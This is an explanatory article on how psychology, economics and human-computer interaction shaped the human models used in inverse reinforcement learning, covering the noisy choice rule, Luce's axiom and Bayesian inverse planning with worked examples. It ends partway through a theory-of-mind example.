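# How psychology and human-computer interaction shaped the models of people used to infer rewards

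## Inferring what people want from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out what a person or animal wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much it is worth, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the researcher starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

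To infer rewards from behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. This assumption is called the human model. Psychologists built models of human choice long before anyone in machine learning needed one, and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use machines, built their own.

Reward inference means estimating a person's reward function from any kind of evidence, including actions, choices between two items and corrections. Evidence other than actions can be easier to provide. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that saying you would like coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight several days in a row. But inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which learns from actions, came first, and the other methods share its difficulties.

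### A walk to dinner

A person stands in the south-west corner of a town laid out as a five-by-five grid. A noodle bar is three steps north, and a curry house is seven steps away, four east and three north. The person walks east, then north, to the curry house. An observer who has seen only this walk wants to know how much the person values each meal.

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Each square is a state, and the four possible steps are the actions. A transition rule gives the probability of landing on each square after a given step. Here a step north always moves the walker one square north, though on an icy street it might not. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present square and step, not on how the walker got there. The reward function R gives each square a number, which in this town is zero everywhere except at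 the two restaurants, where the walk ends. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a meal worth 10 that is three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

A policy is a rule for which step to take on each square, or with what probability to take each one. The value of a square s under a policy π is the discounted reward that the walker can expect to collect by starting there and following π:

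V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any square. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, give the standard way to find it, the Bellman equation. For rewards attached to squares it reads

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over steps a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

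A square's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best square the walker can reach next. We can calculate these values by working backwards from the restaurants. The squares next to the noodle bar are worth at least 0.9 times as much as a plate of noodles, the squares beyond them at least 0.81 times as much, and so on out to the corner.

Now the observer can learn something from the walk. From the corner, noodles count for 0.9³ of their reward and curry for 0.9⁷, so a person who plans perfectly goes to the curry house only if curry is worth at least 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times as much as noodles. If the person is more patient, with γ = 0.99, the four extra steps matter little, and the same walk shows only that curry is worth at least 1.04 times as much. The conclusion about the person's tastes therefore depends heavily on the discount factor.

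### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They took the states, actions, transitions, discount factor and behaviour of an optimal agent as known, and asked which reward function the agent is optimising. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) state the problem more generally. They start with an MDP with the reward removed and a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and look for the reward function that best explains the trajectories.

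One of Ng and Russell's two motives was practical. They wanted a reward function from which to build an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain". Writing such a function by hand is hard. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer can reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also account for the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and decide how much each factor matters. Recordings of human drivers already reflect these trade-offs. A reward function also transfers better than a policy. If a street closes, a walker can no longer follow a rule such as "turn left at the third square", but their preference for curry still applies. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes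 by 16 to 24 per cent.

The other motive was scientific. Ng and Russell wanted to find the reward that a natural system pursues, and they treated reinforcement learning as one of the "potential models for human and animal learning". The standard example is a foraging bee. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, had modelled how an animal's brain might learn to predict rewards such as food. The modeller has to supply the reward that such a model learns from. But a bee presumably weighs nectar against distance, time and danger, and nobody can know in advance how much weight it gives each, so the weights have to be inferred from watching bees.

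So the study of behaviour was part of IRL from the start. Alongside machine learning research, Russell's 1998 paper cites work on bees, horses' gaits and birdsong, as well as a paper by the economist John Rust (the co-author of the 2026 survey) on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality.

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper knowingly assumed that people act optimally. In an interview in *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that as a graduate student he knew the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who documented systematic errors in human judgement. He thought their critique of rationality did not settle what AI should aim for, because the field was not trying to copy humans. That is a fair position for someone designing a machine, but it is much harder to defend for someone inferring what people want from their behaviour, because their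 errors are part of the evidence. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field in The Gradient, reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

### Many rewards for one walk

Even with a perfect planner the problem has no single answer. Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions fit. Suppose the observed policy takes action a₁ on every square (one can always relabel the actions so that it does). Write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and R for the list of rewards. The policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

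(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the values the agent gets by following the policy. The factor in front of it compares where the chosen action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the policy leads anywhere better.

A reward of zero on every square makes every walk optimal, including the one to the curry house. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which walks are optimal. Even without these degenerate cases, the walk fits any ratio of curry reward to noodle reward above 1.52, so we can't tell from the walk whether the person mildly prefers curry or detests noodles.

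Another family of solutions is subtler. Put a bench on one of the squares along the way, and suppose that the walker gains 4.5 by stepping onto it and loses 5 by stepping off. The loss comes one step after the gain, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the two cancel. This person walks exactly like someone who does not care about benches. The same holds for any function h of the squares if we add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route to a restaurant, the added terms cancel in pairs until only −h(start) is left (taking h as zero at the restaurants). This is the same for every route, so the ranking of routes does not change. Rawat and Rust trace the result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, and they stress that the equivalence holds only while the transitions stay the same. Suppose the observer has attached the gain of 4.5 to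 one particular step, and roadworks then divert that step away from the bench. The predicted walker still gains the 4.5 but never loses the 5, and may now take a different route. This ambiguity therefore undermines the main attraction of a reward function, which was that it would transfer to new surroundings.

If the reward may depend on the step as well as the square, the town has 25 × 4 = 100 unknown rewards. A policy that gives a probability to each of the four steps has only 75 free numbers, 25 too few to determine the rewards, because the four probabilities must add up to one on every square. Economists often make up the difference by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but fail in a new setting.

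Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rule of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards, so that most squares end up with a reward of zero. This rule is sensible for getting a machine to copy the walk, but it is a doubtful guide to what the person wants. It favours a reward function that puts all the reward on the curry house, and the person may also like noodles.

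Further observation helps more than a better rule of thumb. Suppose the roadworks lengthen the route to the curry house, and the person still goes there when it is eight steps away but settles for noodles when it is nine. The ratio must then lie between 1.69 and 1.88. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the ambiguity that such experiments can remove from the ambiguity that remains because the same preferences can be written down in several ways. It argues that the second kind is in some ways superficial.

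The ambiguity also makes estimates hard to evaluate. Comparing estimated reward values with the true ones is misleading because very different values can produce the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi recommend working out the policy that the estimated reward leads to and measuring how much value it loses under the person's true reward. This is a reasonable measure, but it requires knowing the true reward, which nobody does outside a simulation or a carefully designed experiment.

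### Where the human model comes in

Instead of picking one reward function, an observer can keep all the candidates and weigh them. Rawat and Rust credit Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with putting IRL in this form, which is Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the observer found the reward function R before the walk. The left-hand side, the posterior, is how plausible the observer finds it afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's older margin rule implicitly uses a prior, because it is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one particular prior, in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero.

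The middle term, P(actions | R), is the human model. It gives the probability that a person with reward function R would take these actions. The observer has to get this model from somewhere other than the grid or the recording.

How much hangs on it is easy to work out for the walk. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely beforehand. A curry lover values curry at 10 and noodles at 6, and a noodle lover the reverse. With γ = 0.9 the curry lover does best at the curry house (4.78 against 4.37) and the noodle lover at the noodle bar (7.29 against 2.87). The person makes the detour of four extra steps to the curry house. Four human models give four different conclusions:

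| Assumed human model | Chance of this trip for a curry lover | Chance of this trip for a noodle lover | Probability of a curry lover, given the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly and knows the town | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Makes the better trip eight times in ten | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Has never heard of the noodle bar | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Thinks each restaurant is in the other's building | 0 | 1 | 0% |

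A person who has never heard of the noodle bar would have gone to the curry house anyway, so the trip gives no evidence about which meal they prefer. In the last row, the inferred preference is the opposite of the one in the first. Someone who walks seven steps to the far building because they wrongly believe it serves noodles prefers noodles. The steps are identical in every row, so observing them more accurately would not help to choose between the rows.

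Conversely, an observer who knows the reward can learn about the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who could safely assume that servers want to win the game. Anderson's team used the choice of where to serve to estimate what servers believed about their chances. When both reward and beliefs are unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that inferring the reward is impossible without any restrictions on the human model.

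Ramachandran and Amir modelled people's choices with the noisy choice rule, under which people usually take the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has since used some version of this rule. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still found "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people whose reasoning is limited. They also argue that human chess players cannot be perfect optimisers, because the program AlphaZero beats all of them.

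Psychologists and HCI researchers had been working on the missing term for their own reasons. Psychologists study how people decide, including when they decide badly. They also study how people infer one another's wants and beliefs in daily life, which is the same problem the observer faced at the curry house. HCI researchers build user models, which predict how a person will use an interface, such as how long a driver will take to find a button on a dashboard screen or which menu a newcomer will open first. IRL researchers ask what reward explains a person's behaviour, and to answer they need a model of how people decide, which they must borrow or invent.

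## The noisy choice rule and its origin in psychology

The noisy choice rule makes better options exponentially more likely. If option a has value v(a), the person picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, including a. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Researchers also call the rule softmax, or Boltzmann rationality, because physicists use the same formula for how molecules spread over energy levels.

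Take two options whose values differ by 1. The better one then has probability 1 / (1 + e^−β):

| β | Better option | Worse option | Odds on the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | even |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |

A person who follows this rule is less likely to choose the worse option when it is worse by a larger margin. Suppose the options are the two trips through the town in the previous section. Compared with the other trip, going to the curry house gives the curry lover 0.41 more reward and the noodle lover 4.42 less. At β = 0.5, the curry lover goes there 55 per cent of the time and the noodle lover 10 per cent, so an observer who sees the trip should raise the probability that the person is a curry lover from 50 to 85 per cent. At β = 2, the same trip raises it to 99.98 per cent.

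Choices alone do not reveal β, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A value of β, such as 2, can therefore be interpreted only once that scale is fixed.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to rank items by comparing them two at a time. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended this rule to sets of any size in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) and derived it from an assumption about how people choose.

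*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states Luce's choice axiom exactly. The probability of picking option *a* from a large set must equal the probability that the pick falls within a smaller set containing *a*, times the probability of picking *a* when only the smaller set is available. Suppose a person picks curry over noodles three times in four, and then a pizzeria opens and they go there on a fifth of evenings. The other evenings must still split three to one, so the person picks curry 60 per cent of the time and noodles 20 per cent. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of being picked over every other, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed strength and people pick it with probability proportional to that strength.

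To make strength an exponential function of value, we must also assume that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values. Pitis gives the argument. Suppose a is worth 1 more than b, and b is worth 1 more than c. The odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. A difference of 2 therefore gives the square of the odds for a difference of 1, a difference of 3 gives the cube, and only an exponential function rises in this way. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any rising function of the difference would satisfy the axiom. The exponential form is therefore only a convention in the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers use to learn from people's choices between two answers.

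### Reasons the observer cannot see

According to *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019), psychology differed from economics in treating choices as probabilistic and dependent on the options available. Economists found a way to account for this randomness while still assuming that people always choose the best option. In the version that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, the randomness comes from what the observer can't see. The person maximises v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is the part of the value the observer can model and ε(a) is a "shock" known only to the person, such as the added appeal of the noodle bar when a friend is waiting there.

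If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, then the noisy choice rule gives the exact probability that the person chooses option a. In this case β equals 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the shocks, so β measures how much the observer is missing, not the person's competence. The Gumbel distribution is used largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive but note that other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, give no simple formula. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent shocks from a single distribution, Luce's axiom holds only if that distribution is Gumbel.

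In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's model from single choices to sequences, in a study of when Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced engines. Someone who plans ahead knows that there will be new shocks tomorrow. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This "soft" Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary one with a smooth approximation. If two actions are each worth 10 and β is 1, the state is worth 10.69, because the person will get to take whichever action has the better shock.

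### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the rule in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* without any theory of how people choose. Suppose an observer knows only some averages from recorded drives, such as kilometres of motorway and number of left turns per trip. Many probability distributions over routes would match those averages. Ziebart's team chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. They followed the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that one should assume no more structure than the data require. The resulting distribution gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ · f), where f lists the route's features and θ gives each feature a weight. The weights define the reward function, and their overall size takes the place of β.

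To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess and works backwards through the road network to calculate the soft values. It then works forwards to calculate how often a driver with those weights would use each kind of road. If real drivers use motorways more often than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the predicted averages match those of real drivers.

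The team tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In the results reproduced in Hussain's lecture slides, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the predicted routes matched 78.8 per cent of the drivers' actual routes by distance, against 77.3 per cent for a step-by-step model in the style of Bayesian IRL and 75.3 per cent for a margin method. The differences are small, and they measure only how well each method predicted routes, since nobody knew the drivers' true rewards.

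The 2008 version counted the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of the person's choices, which made risky routes look too attractive when outcomes were uncertain. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced this measure with "causal" entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices.

The method had a link to HCI from the start. The 2007 extended abstract by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey lists Anind Dey's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), presents the method as a model of human decisions.

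Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, connects the entropy argument to Herbert Simon's proposal that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only how far a person falls short of the best option on average. The distribution with the highest entropy is then the noisy choice rule, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. With two options whose values differ by 1, an average loss of 0.12 corresponds to β = 2 and a loss of 0.38 to β = 0.5. The derivation depends on the premise that the observer knows the size of the errors but not their direction.

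### The same equations, reached separately

Rawat and Rust show that the 2010 method is nearly identical to the model Rust published in the 1980s, with the same choice probabilities and the same soft Bellman equation. Adjusting the weights until the averages match is also the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, the economists' usual method. Economists and reinforcement learning researchers had little contact. According to Pitis, economists had derived the soft Bellman equation decades before reinforcement learning researchers used it. Rawat and Rust mention a team that rederived the choice rule from Gumbel shocks in 2024.

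The fields still disagree about what the randomness in people's choices represents. Economists assume that the person makes no mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) treats the randomness as error, but it computes values with the ordinary Bellman equation, which assumes the person will make no errors in the future. Later IRL work assumes that people prefer randomness itself, and Rawat and Rust do not see why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

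Choice data may not show whether an unusual choice was a mistake, but the difference affects what a helpful machine should do. If a curry lover goes to the noodle bar one evening by mistake, an assistant should steer them back to curry next time, but if they went to meet a friend, it should not intervene.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom goes back to a 1960 review of his book by the economist Gerard Debreu. In its popular form, a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. All three options have the same value, so under the noisy choice rule each gets a third, and driving falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Intuitively, driving should stay at 50 per cent and each bus should get 25. Changing β can't produce this split, because the three values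 are equal.

McFadden's own solution was the nested logit model (1978), in which the modeller must decide which options are similar enough to share a nest. The person in effect chooses a nest and then an option within it. An extra parameter, λ, sets how much a second bus adds to the appeal of the bus nest. At λ = 1, driving's predicted share is 33 per cent, as before. It rises to 41 per cent at λ = 0.5 and returns to 50 per cent as λ approaches 0.

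This is a serious problem for IRL, because many routes are nearly identical. In the five-by-five town, one shortest route leads to the noodle bar and 34 lead to the curry house (a 35th would pass the noodle bar, where the walk would end). If a person chooses among these routes and values them all equally, the rule gives a 34 in 35 chance that they go to the curry house. An observer who relies on the rule therefore learns very little from seeing someone go there.

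The probabilities also depend on whether the rule applies to whole routes or to single steps. If the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between bus colours, Ramachandran and Amir's step-by-step version gives the car 50% and each bus 25%. Rawat and Rust call this "label bias" and list it as a defect because equally good routes get different probabilities. But the result is sensible for the buses, and whether it is a defect in other cases depends on whether the person choosing sees routes that share a first step as really different options.

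### Counting similar routes together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the rule so that similar routes share their probability:

P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)) / Σ s(route, other route).

R is the total reward of the route. The similarity s is highest for two routes with the same features and falls towards zero as their features diverge. The sum runs over all routes, including the route itself, so a route with many similar alternatives has a large denominator. For the commuter, the denominator is 2 for each bus and 1 for the car, which again gives 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. Unlike McFadden's nests, this method doesn't require sorting routes into groups, but someone still has to choose the features that determine similarity.

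Bobu's team tested this online using a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route to the left and one to the right, and 47.5 per cent of them chose left. Another group of 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The standard rule predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent. This is clear evidence against the standard rule, but a group of 37 is too small to show whether the extra routes had a small effect or none.

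A model that predicts people's choices better may not infer their rewards better, so the team also simulated people with known rewards. The rule that the simulated people followed, whether LESS or the standard rule, recovered their rewards better than the other. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on whether it describes real people more accurately, and the main evidence that it does is the grid experiment.

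Twelve volunteers then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew their true rewards, so the team measured only how stable the estimates were when the computer drew a different sample of alternative movements. In two of the three tasks, LESS was more stable when learning from one demonstration at a time. When the team pooled all twelve demonstrations, the standard rule was more stable.

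Luce's axiom has other problems besides duplicates. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), which tests an AI system for such effects, lists others that researchers have found in people. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is plainly worse than one option makes people more likely to choose that option. The noisy choice rule can't reproduce this, because under it a new option can only take probability away from the old ones. LESS would make the prediction worse, since the decoy resembles the option that it makes more popular.

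### One rule for many kinds of evidence, and a β for each

Researchers have kept the rule partly because it is easy to apply. Milli shows that it covers many kinds of evidence once the observer specifies what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, a person who switches a robot off is choosing a trajectory in which it stays still over the one it was about to complete. Physical corrections and spoken instructions fit the same scheme. The rule also allows for mistakes. If the observer assumes perfect planning, a single slip permanently rules out the true reward function, but under the noisy choice rule it only makes that function less probable.

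The parameter β sets how much less likely a person is to choose a worse option, and many researchers set it to 1 or another fixed number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), asked whether this matters. They compared demonstrations, choices between two trajectories, and emergency stops in simulated grid worlds. To estimate β for each kind of feedback, they gave the simulated person a known reward function, collected some feedback, and took the β that made this feedback most probable. The fitted β gave much better reward estimates than the default when the feedback was very noisy.

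Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. The table at the start of this section shows why. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose values differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 38 per cent, so the mistake is only weak evidence against it. At β = 5, the probability is 0.7 per cent, and the observer will favour another reward function under which the choice was right. If the person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, even when β is too low. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low β when in doubt.

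They also found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when β is high, but less informative when β is low, even if the person is equally noisy in both. A demonstration can provide more information because it is a choice among all possible trajectories, while a comparison is a choice between two. But a noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, many of which provide little information about the reward. In a comparison, the machine can select two trajectories that separate the reward functions it is still unsure about. This counts against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

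A study with seven people gave similar results. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was especially helpful when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. With such a small sample and a deliberately awkward interface, the study can show that the effect occurs, but not how common it is. The method also requires people to pursue a reward function given to them by someone else, which is easy in a grid world and much harder in daily life.

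### Errors in a consistent direction

For any positive β, the rule gives the better option the higher probability, so it cannot represent a person who regularly picks the worse of two options. A shopper might prefer the cereal on the bottom shelf but take the one at eye level seven times in ten. An observer using the rule with β = 2 will conclude that she values the eye-level cereal more, by 0.42. Watching more of her shopping trips will make the observer more confident in this mistake. A negative β would fit her choice of cereal, but it would also imply that she tends to pick the worse option everywhere else in the shop.

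Ho and Griffiths (2021) observe in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that designers of interactive systems commonly assume that people are rational, with some randomness, despite the errors that Kahneman and Tversky documented.

Adjusting β can reduce some of the errors that biases cause in reward estimates. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases and fitted β as before. This improved the estimates for short-sighted people and for people who attend only to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and the fitted rule often did much worse than a model given the exact bias. For the most short-sighted simulated people, the rule could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but many different reward functions fit about equally well, and the fitted β did not recover the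 right one.

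## How people infer one another's goals

Anyone who watched the walk to the curry house would form an opinion about the walker's tastes without using a formula. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to work out what others want, believe and intend from what they do. In the 2000s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to treat IRL as a hypothesis about how people make these inferences. They proposed that an observer has a rough mental model of how people plan and uses it to work backwards from what someone does to what they want.

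### Infants expect efficient action

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a qualitative account of how we make sense of other people in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We assume that they pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra found that infants of six to twelve months seem to expect efficient action, even from moving shapes.

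Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, describe how the infant experiments worked. One group of infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group watched the same jump with nothing in the way. The experimenters then moved the obstacle aside and showed both groups the old jump and a new, straight path. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. The first group looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar, because it was no longer the efficient route. The second group looked equally long at both.

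Infants seem to take an inefficient action as a sign of a more complicated goal. In another experiment, an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants copied her a week later. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the others used their hands.

Gergely and Csibra explained such findings by proposing that an infant who knows any two of the surroundings, the goal and the action can work out the third. Baker's team objected that this treats the inference as a deduction, with no degrees of confidence. They showed 16 adults a mouse that ran to a piece of cheese from several starting points, always through the same unmarked spot. The adults became more confident with each run that the mouse would pass through that spot again, and a theory needs probabilities to explain such gradual learning.

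### Running a planner in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, supplied them with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

This has the same form as Bayesian IRL, with a goal in place of the reward function R. The paper also calls inverse planning "inverse reinforcement learning" and cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper for the term. The middle term again combines a Markov decision process with the noisy choice rule. In a maze, each straight step carries a penalty of 1 and each diagonal step a penalty of √2 until the agent reaches its goal, and β sets how reliably the agent takes the route with the lowest total penalty.

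The two fields use these methods differently. In IRL, almost any list of numbers can serve as a reward function, whereas people think of goals as particular objects and places. Ho and Griffiths connect this difference to the data available, since psychologists want to explain how people draw conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, while engineers often have large sets of recordings. Baker's team also compared its models with human judgments, which earlier work on IRL had not done.

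Their models differ in what can count as a goal. Suppose a woman walking down the street suddenly turns and runs the other way.

- Under M1 she has one fixed goal, so the turn can only be noise.
- Under M2 her goal can switch, so she may have changed her mind.
- Under M3 she can have a subgoal, such as posting a letter before going on.
- H is a rule of thumb: her goal is probably whatever she last moved towards.

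H is an extreme case of M2 in which the goal can change freely after every step, so earlier steps carry no information about the current goal. In less extreme cases, M2 gives older steps less weight but still uses them. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that an agent is heading for A and not B, and the next step fits both equally well. Under M1 the observer stays at 90 per cent. Under M2, with a 25 per cent chance after each step that the agent picks again at random between A and B, confidence in A drops to 80 per cent, and under H it drops to 50. If the next step is instead four times as likely for someone heading to B, confidence in A falls to 69 per cent under M1, 50 under M2 and 20 under H.

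### Aliens in a maze

In Experiment 1, 16 volunteers from MIT watched dots move across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The cover story was that scientists had filmed aliens, each heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap the aliens could walk through. The team varied the position of C, the wall and the path, and paused the films at different points, to make 99 clips. After each clip the volunteers picked the likeliest goal and rated the other two against it.

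The volunteers took account of routes the alien could have taken but didn't. When the alien walked around a wall with a gap in it, the volunteers thought goal B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The same walk around a solid wall did not make them think B less likely. If the alien then turned towards B after all, they quickly changed their answer to B.

Experiment 2 used 95 clips and another 16 volunteers, who saw the alien's whole path and judged which goal it had "in mind" at an earlier point. The 23 volunteers in Experiment 3 watched an alien reach the same place from up to four starting points and predicted its route from a new one. In some conditions every path bent through the same unmarked square, which suggested a subgoal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the volunteers' average ratings, where 1 is perfect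 agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Present goal (Experiment 1) | Past goal (Experiment 2) | Next route (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, goal can switch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

H does nearly as well as M2 in Experiment 1 because most clips show an alien walking fairly directly to one place. Its last step then points to the same goal as the rest of its path, so ignoring the earlier steps loses nothing. The two models are separated by the clips with a gap in the wall, paused at the tenth or eleventh step. By the tenth step, the alien's latest movements fit A and B equally well, but it has already walked around the wall or through the gap. When it had gone around, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M1, M2 and M3 all reproduce this, while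 H makes A and B almost equally likely. On the eleventh step, some aliens turned clearly towards B, and the volunteers switched to B. H and M2 reproduce the switch, M3 does so only weakly, and M1 still favours A because of the accumulated evidence. Only M2 matches people in both situations, and these few clips are better evidence for it than the overall difference between 0.97 and 0.96.

In Experiment 2, models M1 and M3 fail because they assume one final goal for the whole path. They give the same answer for every point along it, whereas the volunteers' answers changed. In Experiment 3, the models that let the goal switch fail because they treat each bend in the path as a change of mind. They therefore predict more arbitrary changes on the next trip, while people expected the alien to pass through the same square again.

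No single model of goals therefore fits all three experiments. In each one, the model that gave the observed paths the highest probability also best matched the volunteers' judgments. Baker and colleagues suggest that the volunteers inferred both the kind of goal the aliens had and the specific goal. If so, people adjust their model of people to the person they are watching, which most IRL methods do not do. Three experiments are weak evidence for this, though, especially because the researchers drew the paths themselves.

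In Experiment 1, M1 fitted best with a β of 0.5 and M2 with a β of 2. A lower β means noisier behavior. M1's is lower because the model does not allow for changes of mind, which leaves noise as the only explanation for an alien's detour. The aliens were fictional and had no β or true goal, so these values describe the volunteers' expectations.

### Beliefs as well as desires

The 2009 models assume that the agent knows the whole maze, but people often don't know their surroundings this well. An observer who forgets this will misread them, like the observer in the first section who did not realise that the walker had mixed up the two restaurants. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended inverse planning to infer beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues,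 2017) tested a full version.

In one example, a hungry student is looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, so at most two of the Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks can come on any day. From the office door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats Korean food. Observers infer that the student likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and went around the building expecting to find the Mexican truck, which wasn't there.

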